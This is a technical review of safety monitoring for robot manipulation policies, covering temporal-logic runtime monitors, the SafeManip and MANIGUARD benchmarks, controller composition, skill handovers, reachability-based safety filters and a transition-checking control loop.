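*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) describes how a computer can translate any LTLf rule into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the rule. The automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and reading. The program has to store only the current state, however long the run lasts.

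With weak until, the release rule needs three states:

- *Idle*: no jar is on its way in. The automaton moves to Waiting when a jar starts to enter.
- *Waiting*: the jar is partly inside. The automaton returns to Idle when the jar is fully inside, and moves to Violated if the hand releases the jar before that.
- *Violated*: the automaton stays here whatever happens.

Here are two attempts, one safe and one with a premature release.

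| Reading | Safe attempt | State | Premature release | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | held, outside | Idle | held, outside | Idle |
| 2 | held, starting to enter | Waiting | held, starting to enter | Waiting |
| 3 | held, halfway in | Waiting | released, halfway in | Violated |
| 4 | held, fully inside | Idle | falling | Violated |
| 5 | released, fully inside | Idle | on the floor | Violated |

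The hand opens in both attempts, but only the second breaks the rule. The automaton reports the violation at the third reading, when the fingers have already opened, so it can't save this jar. (Blocking the command before the robot carries it out is a matter for the control loop.)

This rule also misses the case where the jar gets fully inside and the arm then drags it halfway out before letting go. The automaton returned to Idle when the jar was inside, so it does not detect the mistake. A simpler rule, that the arm must never release a jar that is only partly inside, would catch both mistakes. It needs no memory because it depends only on conditions at the moment of release.

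Some prerequisites, such as switching off the shelf's heating, leave no visible trace, so the monitor needs the automaton's state as a record of earlier steps.

### Starting again after a violation

Once the monitor enters the *violated* state, it cannot leave, which is normal for this kind of automaton. In its smallest form, a monitor has at most one violated state, according to *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019). A single state with no exit is enough to determine whether a run broke the rule, but not how often or for how long.

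Huang and colleagues solve this by giving every rule a second formula for when the monitor can restart. For the rule "reach in only when the door is open", the monitor can restart when the door is fully open or the hand has left the cabinet. Suppose the arm reaches through a half-open door at the sixth second, withdraws at the eighth, opens the door fully and reaches in again. A plain monitor would stay in its violated state from the sixth second to the end. SafeManip's monitor records one violation lasting two seconds, returns to its initial state, and records no violation on the second attempt. If the door were still half open the second time, it would record a second violation.

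Re-arming means only that the monitor can test the rule again. After an unsafe placement, SafeManip's monitor re-arms when the object settles, when the robot grasps it again, or when five seconds have passed. Because of the time limit, it would re-arm even if the jar had shattered. A robot that treated re-arming as permission to continue could therefore encounter another hazard.

*MANIGUARD* doesn't re-arm its monitors, because it needs only one verdict per rollout.

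### Counting violations per opportunity

SafeManip has ten rule templates in eight categories: collisions, stable grasps, stable releases, contamination, the start of a skill, obstructed doors and drawers, containment, and access to enclosures. Huang and colleagues applied them to seven policies, using 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with 50 rollouts per policy and task. Five of the policies ran on the kitchen tasks. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of kitchen rollouts and 3% to 27% of tabletop rollouts broke at least one rule.

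To separate safe policies from inactive ones, they also divide violations by opportunities:

violations per trigger = *V* / *N*.

*N* is the number of times an event, such as the jar starting to enter the cabinet, made the rule apply, and *V* is the number of violations that followed. For a single rule, this is close to *v*, the earlier measure of risk once the robot has reached the dangerous stage.

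Pooling the rules makes the ratio harder to interpret, so the rates for separate categories are safer to rely on. Suppose a robot places ten jars and releases two of them badly, a violation rate of 20%. If it also brushes against the door frame 30 times, and each brush is too short to count as a violation, the pooled rate falls to 2 in 40, or 5%, even though the robot has become clumsier. This could matter in practice, because Huang and colleagues count unintended contacts as triggers, and failed rollouts contained more triggers than successful ones on tasks of similar complexity. In one of their comparisons, collisions and skill starts made up 88% of all triggers.

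### Longer tasks and more capable policies

On the kitchen tasks, the risk per trigger, averaged over the policies, rose from about 0.03 on single-step tasks to about 0.075 on long ones. The share of rollouts with at least one violation rose from 12% to 60%. The policies had more opportunities to break a rule on long tasks, and they were also more likely to break one at each opportunity.

Huang and colleagues interpret the increase as a real loss of reliability. That is plausible, but long tasks may also contain a larger share of difficult events, such as putting things into cupboards or onto plates. A policy that released a jar equally well at the start and end of a task could still show a higher average on long tasks. Comparing the same event early and late in a rollout would separate the two explanations.

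More capable policies were safer on LIBERO, where success and violations per trigger had a correlation of −0.99. On the kitchen tasks the correlation was +0.66, so more capable policies tended to be less safe, but this figure comes from five policies and isn't statistically significant. Five unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, nearly a quarter of the time. The kitchen correlation therefore doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that the most capable policies are often the least safe per opportunity.

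A comparison within one policy gives better evidence. Huang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5 on the same 50 kitchen tasks after each of three kinds of training. Success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the pooled rate of violations per trigger barely changed, staying between 0.049 and 0.055 with overlapping confidence intervals.

The total stayed stable while two kinds of violation changed in opposite directions. The more capable versions lost their grip less often (0.025 violations per trigger instead of 0.044), but more often failed to get transferred contents into the intended container (0.082 instead of 0.038). Violations of the rules on reaching into enclosures appeared only after training on the target tasks, which taught the robot to carry a jar to the cabinet and so gave it new ways to fail there.

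### Policies trained on safe demonstrations

*MANIGUARD* contains 200 base tasks in six families, each built so that a robot can succeed unsafely or fail safely. It provides 8,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without breaking a rule. It tests policies before and after training on these demonstrations, in more than 23,000 rollouts.

Before this training, the policies broke no rules in 78% to 83% of rollouts, but in many of those the robot never touched a relevant object. Among rollouts where it did, which *MANIGUARD* calls engaged, the policies broke a rule in 30% to 54%.

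For π0.5, training raised the share of engaged rollouts from 41% to 84% and cut the violation rate among them from 54% to 21%. The violation rate over all rollouts, which is the product of the two, fell only from about 22% to 18%. For π0, engaged rollouts also became safer, but the robot engaged with the task in nearly every rollout after training, so the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. After training, the four policies still broke a rule in 21% to 42% of engaged rollouts.

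It is unclear how much the safety of the demonstrations contributed, because there is no comparison with policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, unfiltered for violations. Some of the improvement may come from learning to handle the objects, since a robot that grips a jar properly is less likely to drop it.

Among the trained policies, 6% to 21% of successes broke a rule. This range understates the problem in the harder tasks because most of the successes came from the Clutter family, where the robot retrieves an object from among other tableware and no policy ever broke a rule. This can be seen for two policies in the published counts for the standard conditions.

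| Task family | π0.5: successes | Of these, unsafe | π0: successes | Of these, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 132 | 0 | 134 | 0 |
| Drawer or cabinet | 0 | – | 8 | 6 |
| Put a lid on, then move | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Unstack | 24 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Close a jar, then move it | 25 | 4 | 19 | 8 |
| Wipe, then pour | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Total | 191 | 12 | 192 | 30 |

Outside Clutter, 12 of π0.5's 59 successes were unsafe (20%), compared with 30 of π0's 58 (52%). The two policies succeeded about equally often, so comparing only their success rates would not have shown this difference.

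In the cabinet tasks, the robot clears the way, opens a drawer, puts something in and closes it. Training π0.5 on 40 demonstrations per task instead of eight, all of the same kind, left its rate of safe success near zero. Part of the reason may be that safe demonstrations rarely show how to correct a mistake, for example when an object starts to topple as the drawer opens.

Adding the rule to the instruction had mixed effects, even when the policies had been trained with the same wording. With the rule in plain English, the share of π0.5's engaged rollouts that stayed safe rose from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% on the unstacking tasks. With the rule written as an LTLf formula instead, the shares were 69% and 63%, respectively. Describing the hazard did not help the policies in SafeStage, which had no such training. Training on the wording may therefore help, but not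 reliably.

The monitors also recorded when each rollout first broke a rule. The weakest policies usually broke one almost as soon as they touched something. For trained π0.5 on the unstacking tasks, the median first violation came a quarter of the way through the time remaining after first contact. As policies improve, their violations seem to move to later stages, so a short test would miss them.

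### The formula and the facts behind it

People wrote the rules in both benchmarks. Huang and colleagues drew on a workplace safety manual and a food hygiene code, and attached the rules to properties instead of particular objects. Their list covers 262 kinds of object and fixture. A rule about fragile things thus applies to any glass jar or vase labeled "fragile". The labels come from the simulator's data, fixed rules, and language-model suggestions that people checked.

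Software can also draft the rules. *Video2STL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose which events must come before others, based on one video of a person doing the task. The model is prompted to use only a fixed vocabulary and to ignore the person's exact timing. But one video can't show whether an order is necessary. If the person opens the cabinet and then picks up the jar, the reverse order may be just as safe. A careful demonstration also doesn't show what the precautions prevent, so someone who knows the hazards still has to review the draft.

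A formula that looks correct can still misjudge some runs. SafeManip's template for a stable grasp requires the grip to stay stable until the robot releases the object. Taken literally, this rule is violated when the robot is still holding a jar properly at the end of the recording, because no release has occurred. The rule may also accept a drop, since a simple test can register "released" when the jar slips out of the closed fingers. The version that runs therefore uses two rules. One checks that the object stays fixed in the hand, and the other requires evidence that the robot ended the grasp deliberately, such as an opening gripper.

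The definitions of the individual statements matter just as much. Several of those in SafeManip are looser than the rules suggest:

- "Fully open" means at least 60% of the fixture's range. A door with a range of 90 degrees passes at 54, too narrow for the wide jar that needs 80.
- The rule on reaching in tests the door only when the centre of the hand enters the cabinet. If the door drifts back onto the arm later, this rule stays satisfied. A rule that the door must be open *whenever* the hand is inside would cover that case.
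- A collision counts only after more than a second of continuous contact, to exclude harmless grazes. A blow that cracks a jar is over much sooner.
- "Starts to enter" and "is inside" use the same position test. Read literally, the release rule is satisfied at the very moment it begins to apply, so it could hardly ever detect a jar released halfway in.

Other rules may catch some of these cases. For instance, a jar that falls after a bad release breaks the rule that released objects must settle.

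A rule can also be impossible to satisfy. In SafeManip, a robot that has touched raw food must not touch clean things until it has been sanitised, but the simulated kitchen offers no way to sanitise it. Some tasks start with raw food already on the board, so even a policy that copies the demonstration perfectly breaks the rule. Huang and colleagues attribute these violations to the tasks, not to the policy.

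Thresholds differ between benchmarks too. SafeVLA-Bench allows a tilt of 15 degrees, while *MANIGUARD* allows 30 for jars, so a jar tilted by 20 degrees breaks the rule only in SafeVLA-Bench. The two benchmarks' violation rates therefore can't be compared directly.

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on human demonstrations, where violations should be rare. It found violations in 0.73% of the cases it checked in the kitchen tasks, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A reviewer confirmed all 81 violations from both sets of tasks, so the monitor evidently raises few false alarms, at least when people steer the robot. But the reviewer checked only 19 of the cases that had passed. If the monitor had overlooked a violation in 1% of the kitchen cases it passed, it would have missed more violations than it found. The reviewer could also see the monitor's timelines while working, which makes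 agreement more likely.

This kind of audit can't find a hazard that no rule covers. For example, a jar with a third of its base over the shelf's edge satisfies SafeManip's rule for settling if the shelf supports it and it isn't moving. *MANIGUARD* also acknowledges that a "safe" rollout is only one that broke none of the encoded rules. An analysis of unsafe control actions can supply some of the missing rules, and developers can add others after each accident or near miss without retraining the policy.

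### From simulator facts to sensors

Like the scoring programs in SafeStage, both monitors get their facts from the simulator. SafeManip's monitor runs on recordings of finished rollouts, while *MANIGUARD*'s runs during the rollout but never intervenes. On a real robot, the facts would come from sensors and would contain errors.

Reading errors can make an automaton raise false alarms. Suppose the rule is that the door must be open whenever the hand is inside, and the monitor tests the door 80 times during the four seconds the hand is inside. If each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reading "not open", 55% of safe runs would cause a false alarm. Requiring three such readings in a row before raising an alarm would reduce this to fewer than one run in 10,000.

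The other kind of error is harder to notice because its effect persists in the automaton's state. While the jar is in the doorway, the release rule is in its Waiting state. A single false reading of "inside" returns it to Idle, where it does not flag a premature release. If the jar spends two seconds in the doorway and each reading has a 1% chance of this error, the rule is disabled in 33% of runs, and the monitor's output would not show it.

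Requiring several readings in a row helps here too, but not while the hand hides the gap between the jar and the sill. It is safer for the perception program to report "unknown" then, and for the monitor to treat that as "not inside" for the release rule and "not open" for the door rule. The monitor will raise more false alarms, but both rules will still apply when the view is blocked.

General vision-language models may not be accurate enough to supply the facts. *RoboReason* (Anupam, Lal and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on images from cameras on real robots. The models had to put shuffled frames in order, and sort objects by distance from the camera and from left to right. Several struggled. A monitor for the jar needs similar abilities, because it must determine whether the jar is in front of the sill or behind it, and whether the door opened before the arm moved. Extra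 training on automatically generated examples improved the results considerably, so this weakness may not last.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid building a separate detector for every statement. An engineer supplies a few reference images of, for example, an object that the robot has not yet grasped. A pretrained network turns these and the current camera image into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together for similar scenes. The statement counts as true if

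*d* ≤ ε,

where *d* is the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference, and ε is a threshold that the engineer calibrates on data. The usual operators then combine such statements into rules.

In their example, the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four readings, *d* rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the margin ε − *d* falls from 0.082 to 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019. The monitor reports a violation at the fourth reading, when the margin becomes negative. A robot could slow down when the margin gets small, before the rule is broken.

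Kapoor and colleagues report that their monitors agreed well with monitors that used the true state, across several manipulation environments. They also caution that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinction a rule depends on. This is a serious concern for stage transitions, because a jar four centimetres from the shelf's edge and a jar one centimetre over it produce very similar images, while swapping in a different jar may change the image more. Measuring the distance to the edge directly is probably better for such conditions. The method seems more suitable for changes that alter much of the image, such as a door closing.

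Rule-based monitoring on physical robots is still rare. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* notes that learned failure detectors run on real one-armed and two-armed robots, but lists precise, rule-based monitoring of complex robots as a goal for future research. In *MANIGUARD*'s tests on a real arm, an operator scored violations by hand because the automata depend on facts from the simulator.

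Those tests compared simulation and reality in twelve matched settings, with 30 rollouts in each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. Noise may explain part of the low figure, since 30 rollouts give only a rough estimate of how often a rare event happens, and the change from automatic to human scoring adds more noise. The same kinds of mistake appeared in both, such as knocking an object over before opening the drawer. A developer could use the simulator to find out which rules a policy tends to break, but would need the real robot to measure how often it breaks them.

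## Making the end of one skill a safe start for the next

A monitor can stop a robot from releasing a slanted jar, but it doesn't straighten the jar. Designers can prevent some bad handovers by building each skill to end in a state the next can handle. Control engineers had a precise condition for this by the 1990s. Researchers working on learned policies have recently aimed for something similar, usually without a proof.

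### Sequential composition

In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) programmed a robot to bat a ping-pong ball with a flat paddle. The robot had to get the ball over a beam that divided its workspace, then bring it to rest on the paddle at a chosen spot. They chained eleven controllers together because no single controller could do the whole task.

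Each controller Φ has a goal *G*(Φ), the states to which it brings the ball, and a domain *D*(Φ), the states from which it reliably does so. One controller *prepares* another if

*G*(Φ₁) ⊂ *D*(Φ₂).

This can be pictured as a series of funnels, each emptying into the next. The planner's condition *C*ᵢ ⊆ *E*ᵢ₊₁ has the same form, but someone may have written a planner's precondition without testing it, whereas *D* here must contain only states from which the next controller actually works.

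The designer builds the chain backwards:

1. Start with the controller whose goal is the goal of the whole task.
2. Add the controllers that prepare it, then the controllers that prepare those, and so on.
3. Rank the controllers in the order in which they joined.
4. During execution, test the domains in that order and run the first controller whose domain contains the current state.

The program keeps no record of the stage. If someone knocks the ball back, an earlier controller takes over, and if the ball jumps ahead, the program skips the controllers in between. Similarly, in the jar task, if the cabinet door drifted shut before the arm went in, the door-opening skill would run again. The method would not help with a step that doesn't change the measured state, such as switching off the shelf's heating.

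Without noise, every state in any of the domains leads to the final goal. The guarantee also covers safety if each domain excludes the obstacles and every state from which its controller would later drive the ball into one. Both guarantees apply only to the obstacles in the model, and they hold only if the model is right.

Checking the condition can also reveal a missing step. The juggling controller left the ball bouncing at the right spot, but the controller for balancing the ball on the paddle worked only when the ball had almost no vertical energy. Burridge and colleagues therefore added a catching controller between the two to take the energy out. Similarly, an arm that arrives at the cabinet at crossing speed needs a slowing movement before it reaches in.

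### The guarantee on a real robot

Burridge and colleagues had no formula for the domains, so they searched for them in a simulator and kept simple, conservative shapes. The simulator was too inaccurate for the flight over the beam, so they based those domains on measured flights. They then ran three sets of 60 trials.

| Controllers and throws | Successes |
|---|---|
| Only controllers that met the condition, careful throws | 49 (82%) |
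| Backup controllers added and a stricter condition for catching, careful throws | 57 (95%) |
| More controllers added, wild throws | 23 (38%) |

The arrangement that was correct on paper failed eleven times, six of them in the change from catching to balancing. The backup controllers had larger domains that nobody had shown to be safe, and the robot did better with them. A region that someone can prove is often smaller than the region from which the robot would succeed, and a robot pushed out of the proven region still needs something to do. (The stricter catching condition changed at the same time, so the backups may not deserve all the credit.)

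Most of the wild throws landed too far from the paddle for the arm to reach them in time. The robot handled 23 of the 25 that landed near the paddle. The domains were defined by the ball's behavior, on the assumption that the arm could follow its commands. An entry condition for reaching into the cabinet has the same gap if it covers the door and the shelf but not the arm's speed.

Perception errors also triggered false switches between controllers. The program sometimes briefly estimated that the ball was in the small region from which the robot could send it over the beam, so it switched controllers, then switched back when the estimate settled. This happened 98 times in the first set of trials but did little harm, because the program switched back before the paddle hit the ball. If a gripper opens on a false estimate, the program has no time to correct the error before it takes effect.

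### Options

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and reward, describe skills in similar terms. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) call a skill an *option* and give it three parts: an initiation set *I* of states in which it may start, a policy, and a function β(*s*) that gives the probability of stopping in state *s*. Two options fit together if every state the first can reach with β(*s*) > 0 belongs to the initiation set of the second, including states where the chance of stopping is only 1%.

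*I* corresponds to the entry condition and β to the completion condition, but the definition has no counterpart to the safety limits. The robot may start the skill from any state in *I*, but the skill won't necessarily succeed. For example, if the initiation set for releasing the jar is "the hand holds the jar over the shelf", it includes states where the jar is steeply tilted. To get the juggling robot's guarantee, a designer has to restrict *I* to states from which the skill works and stays safe.

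### How much spread the next skill can take

The end states of a learned skill are better described as a distribution than as a fixed set. Suppose one skill leaves the jar tilted by a normally distributed angle with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the next skill tolerates up to 8 degrees either way. The limit is 8/5 = 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, so about 11% of handovers fall outside it. With a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the limit is 2.67 standard deviations from the mean.

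| Standard deviation of the tilt | Handovers outside 8 degrees | Runs with at least one such handover, if there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 11% | 69% |
| 3 degrees | 0.8% | 7% |

The last column assumes ten independent handovers of this kind. A modest gain in consistency removes more than nine in ten of the bad handovers. A designer would have to raise the next skill's tolerance limit from 8 to 13.3 degrees to get the same result without that gain.

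The average tilt matters as well as the spread. If the first skill always grips slightly off centre, so that the mean tilt is 3 degrees, about 5% of handovers still fall outside the next skill's safe starting range even with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Real grasps probably also slip badly more often than a normal distribution predicts.

Perception error reduces the range of tilt readings the robot can safely accept. If the camera's estimate of the tilt can be wrong by up to 2 degrees, the robot can accept only readings of up to 6 degrees to be sure that the jar is within the 8-degree limit. At a standard deviation of 5 degrees, about 23% of jars tilt by more than 6 degrees, so the robot would have to correct many jars that the next skill could have handled.

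### Training skills to fit together

How a skill ends can matter more than how often it succeeds. *Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) cites a comparison of nine grasping policies that all completed their first subtask about 95% of the time, but whose success on the next subtask ranged from 0% to 78%. In another experiment it cites, the altered scenes at subtask boundaries cut the success of four policies by 34% to 67%, and using thirty times as many demonstrations did not remove the drop.

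One remedy is to add a corrective movement between two existing skills, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2019 using short learned policies called transition policies. A separate network estimates how close the current state is to states from which the next skill has succeeded. The transition policy earns a reward whenever that estimate rises, so it could learn to turn the wrist until the jar hangs upright. The existing skills stay as they are. Because the network learns from the next skill's successes, a slanted jar counts as a good starting state if it usually rocks and then settles.

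Another remedy is to retrain the skills themselves. One option is to train the next skill on a wider range of starting states, but it may then end in a wider range of states too, which creates the same problem for the skill after it. Terminal state regularisation, which Lee, Lim, Anandkumar and Zhu introduced in 2021, instead changes the states in which the earlier skill ends. A network learns to distinguish the states in which the first skill ends from the starting states that suit the second. The first skill gets an extra reward for ending in states that the network classifies as good starting states.

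In the tilt example, this would bring the standard deviation down from 5 degrees towards 3. But the reward acts on average behaviour, so a skill can score well and still leave the jar badly slanted once in a hundred runs. It also gives no bound on how far the jar will tilt beyond the next skill's tolerance in those runs. Like transition policies, the method is designed for task success, and it would favour safe endings only if the starting states it copies were chosen for safety.

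Xu, Shang and Ferrara object on practical grounds to training a skill for one particular successor, because every new pairing of skills needs more training. For example, a grasp learned for placing a jar on an open shelf may not suit putting it in a narrow cabinet.

### BATON

BATON leaves the VLA unchanged and stores what it learns about transitions as text. A language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) writes programs that move the arm through free space using ordinary geometry. When the task requires contact, such as gripping a handle, the program calls the VLA with an instruction and a stopping condition.

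BATON handles transitions at three points:

- *Invocation*, within a subtask. Before the VLA takes over, a checking model compares the wrist camera's image with a written readiness condition, for example that the gripper is inside the rim of the basket. If the condition does not hold, the program repositions the arm.
- *Handoff*, between subtasks. Each boundary has a written entry condition. If opening a door has left the wrist rotated, the program turns it back before the next subtask starts.
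- *Lookahead*, also between subtasks. BATON keeps several ways of doing the same subtask and chooses one that suits the rest of the plan, such as a grasp that leaves clearance for a tight space.

In the jar example, lookahead would have the robot grasp the jar low on its body instead of at the rim. Handoff would straighten the wrist after the robot opened the door, and invocation would delay the VLA until the jar was in front of the free space on the shelf.

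The system learns these conditions by trial. An agent that explores a whole task has to get every stage right in one attempt. If each of *K* stages takes *T* attempts on average, this takes on the order of *T*ᴷ attempts, compared with *KT* when the agent practises each stage separately. With *T* = 5 and *K* = 4, the whole-task approach takes 625 attempts, while separate practice takes 20 plus some for the boundaries between stages. The larger figure assumes that the agent learns nothing from partly successful runs. BATON first solves the subtasks, then joins neighbouring ones. When two subtasks work separately but fail together, it looks for the fault at their boundary.

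Xu and colleagues tested BATON on RoboMemArena, a set of 26 simulated kitchen tasks with three to nine stages each. They compared it with Harness VLA, an earlier system that uses the same VLA and language model but explores each task as a whole. Both systems could practice each task up to 20 times in one arrangement of the scene, and were then tested in ten others.

| Task type | Number of tasks | Harness VLA, tasks completed | BATON, tasks completed | BATON, stages completed |
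|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring objects | 4 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Hidden objects | 11 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| Counting | 7 | 14.3% | 64.3% | 83.3% |
| Fixed sequence | 4 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| All | 26 | 23.1% | 63.5% | 82.9% |

The best earlier method on the benchmark completed 46.1% of tasks and 63.9% of stages. The gains of 37.7% and 29.7% in the paper's abstract are relative, equal to 17.4 and 19.0 percentage points.

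BATON's task completion rate is 50 percentage points higher than Harness VLA's on both hidden objects and counting. Its lead in stages completed is largest on hidden objects (78.6% against 2.3%), where the robot has to open and close drawers and microwaves. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement on these tasks directly to the transition memory. But they report that Harness VLA rarely completed one of these tasks during practice, so it had almost nothing stored to use in the test. More efficient exploration could explain a good part of the difference.

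Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, are more informative. Removing one of the three transition memories lowered task completion by 39.4% on average and stage completion by 19.0%. These also appear to be relative figures, which would put task completion at about 38%. Removing the handoff or lookahead memory lowered performance more overall than removing the invocation memory. On the transferring tasks, however, the invocation memory mattered most, because grasping objects on top of a cabinet depended on lining up the wrist camera. Every variant kept the stage-by-stage exploration and none removed all three memories, so the tests don't show the separate effect of the exploration method.

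In one successful run, the robot opened and closed three drawers in turn and put butter in the empty one. At each drawer, the program called the VLA only after the handle was between the fingers, and it turned the wrist back after each opening. At the first drawer, it also chose a grasp that kept the handle within reach for closing.

On a real arm, BATON completed 19 of 40 attempts to put two objects on a plate, compared with 11 for Harness VLA and 3 for π0.5. BATON's lead of eight over Harness VLA is consistent with the simulation results but too small to rule out chance.

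None of these results measures safety. BATON adds a condition to a boundary only when joining two subtasks fails. If the robot leaves the jar leaning against the inside of the door and the task still counts as complete, BATON adds no condition to prevent this next time. A developer could change this by counting a broken safety rule as a failed attempt during exploration, in a simulator or with plastic jars.

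BATON's written entry conditions also depend on a model that checks camera images, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often it accepts a state that isn't ready. The conditions are best read as descriptions of states from which the next subtask will probably succeed.

### States from which harm can still be avoided

Reachability analysis starts from the harm instead of the goal. It computes the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the robot out of harm. Let ℓ(*x*) be a safety margin that is negative when harm has occurred, and let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state that follows when the robot takes action *u* in state *x*. The value of a state is

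*V*(*x*) = min( ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) ).

*V* is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as well as possible from now on. If *V* is zero or more, the robot can still avoid harm. The usual robust version also assumes the worst disturbance within stated limits, such as the strongest push on the arm.

A safety filter uses *V* to check a policy's actions. If an action would lead to a state with a value of at least zero, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the filter replaces it with one that keeps the value at zero or above. A control barrier function *b*, which is zero or more in the safe states, serves the same purpose. One common form allows an action only if *b* at the next step is at least, say, 90% of its current value, so the robot can approach the limit only gradually.

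A filter for one stage can allow a state that is already hopeless for the next. Suppose the arm may carry the jar through the room at 50 centimetres per second but may enter the cabinet at no more than 10, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs

(0.5² − 0.1²) / (2 × 1) = 0.12 metres

to slow down. A filter that knows only the room's limit allows full speed up to the cabinet's sill. When the cabinet's limit takes effect, no action can satisfy it.

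The remedy is to compute the safe states backwards from the last stage. Let *K*ᵢ be the states from which the robot can stay within *L*ᵢ for as long as stage *i* lasts, and leave the stage only into states that belong to all three of *C*ᵢ, *E*ᵢ₊₁ and *K*ᵢ₊₁. For the carrying stage, *K* excludes states in which the arm is moving at full speed within 12 centimetres of the sill. This method resembles the backward chain of controllers, except that the robot does not have to finish, so stopping with the jar in front of the cabinet is safe if the robot can hold it there.

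Such a region certifies safety under its model, but not task success. The certificate still holds under perception error if the designer knows a limit for the error and allows for it. With a position error of up to 2 centimetres and a delay of 50 milliseconds, during which the arm travels 2.5 centimetres, braking has to start 4.5 centimetres earlier, at 16.5 centimetres before the sill. The extra distance won't help with errors that have no small limit, such as when the camera looks through a closed glass door and the program takes the door to be open.

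Contact is harder still. Whether a jar slides or tips when it touches the shelf depends on friction and on exactly where the base lands, and few models predict both well. While the hand holds a jar that is half over the edge, *V* can be positive, because the arm can pull the jar back or push it further in. Once the fingers are clear, the robot no longer controls the jar, and there may be no planned arm movement that can save it. A filter therefore has to evaluate the state after the release.

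### Learned safe regions

Ahmed and Begum (2026) point out in *TAIL-Safe* that reachability and barrier methods need an explicit model of how the system moves, which a policy working from camera images does not have. These methods also become impractical with as many inputs as camera images provide.

Some researchers therefore do the calculation in a latent space. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts how those numbers change with the robot's actions. A classifier trained on examples identifies failures, such as a spilled bag, and a learned version of *V* estimates whether the robot can still avoid them. These methods still aim for safety, and some come with a probabilistic certificate. The certificate is only as reliable as the data and the compressed description. Like the embeddings used to check rules, that description may barely distinguish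 a jar just over the shelf's edge from one just behind it.

TAIL-Safe does without a model of the motion. It estimates from which states, and with which next movement, an existing policy will complete its task. It starts with a score *h* that combines three measurements: how well the camera sees the object, how closely the image resembles the demonstrations, and how near the hand is to a good grasp. A small network changes their weights during the task, because the hand has to block the view in the end. The long-term value is

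*Q*ₜ = min( *h*ₜ, 0.99 × *Q*ₜ₊₁ ),

calculated backwards from +1 for a completed task or −1 for a failure.

In a successful run with scores of 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, working backwards gives a value of 0.40 for the last step and about −0.20 for each of the first three, because the low score at the third step also lowers the values of the steps before it. In a failed run, the −1 at the end makes every earlier value negative, even for harmless steps. A second network learns to predict *Q* from the current state and the proposed movement.

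Ahmed and Begum collected the training data from about 500 runs per task in a simulator they built from photographs of the real scene. They moved objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 30 degrees, and about 40% of the runs failed. The robot carries out a movement if its *Q* is at least zero. Otherwise, the program adjusts the movement in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises *Q* fastest.

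On a real arm, the policy alone succeeded in 25% of attempts to pick up a sweet and 20% of attempts to put one in a bowl. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The baseline figures are less certain, since 25% of the stated 50 attempts is not a whole number.

In a comparison on stored data, a learned barrier function detected unsafe movements almost as well as TAIL-Safe, but corrected only 6.9% of them, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. The barrier's output was nearly flat in the unsafe region, so it barely indicated which way to move. However, Ahmed and Begum counted a correction as successful if their own *Q* became positive, which favours TAIL-Safe because it raises *Q* directly.

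They call the region an empirical safe set and don't claim a formal guarantee. "Safe" here means that the policy will probably finish the task. A positive *Q* doesn't rule out a collision with a neighbouring glass, because none of the three measurements covers it. The correction doesn't account for such a collision either, since it moves the arm towards higher predicted success and checks only that the arm can physically make the movement.

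Contact makes the estimate too optimistic. The simulator predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. *Q* is also unreliable when the scene changes more than it did in training or when the arm is in an unfamiliar position. The warning time is unclear because the paper gives 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. At 20 centimetres per second, the arm would travel 8.2 centimetres in the longer time and about half a centimetre in the shorter.

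Ahmed and Begum used *Q* to keep one policy on course, but it could also test a handover between skills, though they did not try this. Before starting the placing skill, the robot would compute that skill's *Q* for the state in which the grasping skill ended and the placing skill's first proposed movement. A negative value would mean that the state lies outside the placing skill's estimated domain. For a glass jar, the score would also need terms for the tilt and the distance to the shelf's edge, which their method lets a designer add.

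## Transition checks in the control loop and what follows a failed check

The control loop has to act on an alarm, a broken rule or a low safety score in time to protect the jar. It has to pause the robot before the next stage, check whether that stage may begin, and take a safe action if the check fails.

### The loop

```
stage ← "open the door"
every 50 milliseconds:
    read the sensors and estimate the current stage
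    if a safety limit is broken, or the estimate conflicts with "stage":
        discard the rest of the action chunk
        respond to the failure
    else if the next movement would begin a new stage:
        pause before that movement
        test: is the old stage complete?
              do the new stage's entry conditions hold?
              is any other hazard present?
        ALLOW  (every test passes):
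              discard the rest of the chunk
              stage ← new stage
              get a new chunk from a fresh image
              repeat the tests until the commitment point
        HOLD   (a test is undecided, or may soon pass):
              wait or look again, up to a time limit
        REFUSE (a test fails and waiting won't help, or time is up):
              discard the rest of the chunk
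              respond to the failure
    else:
        carry out the next movement
```

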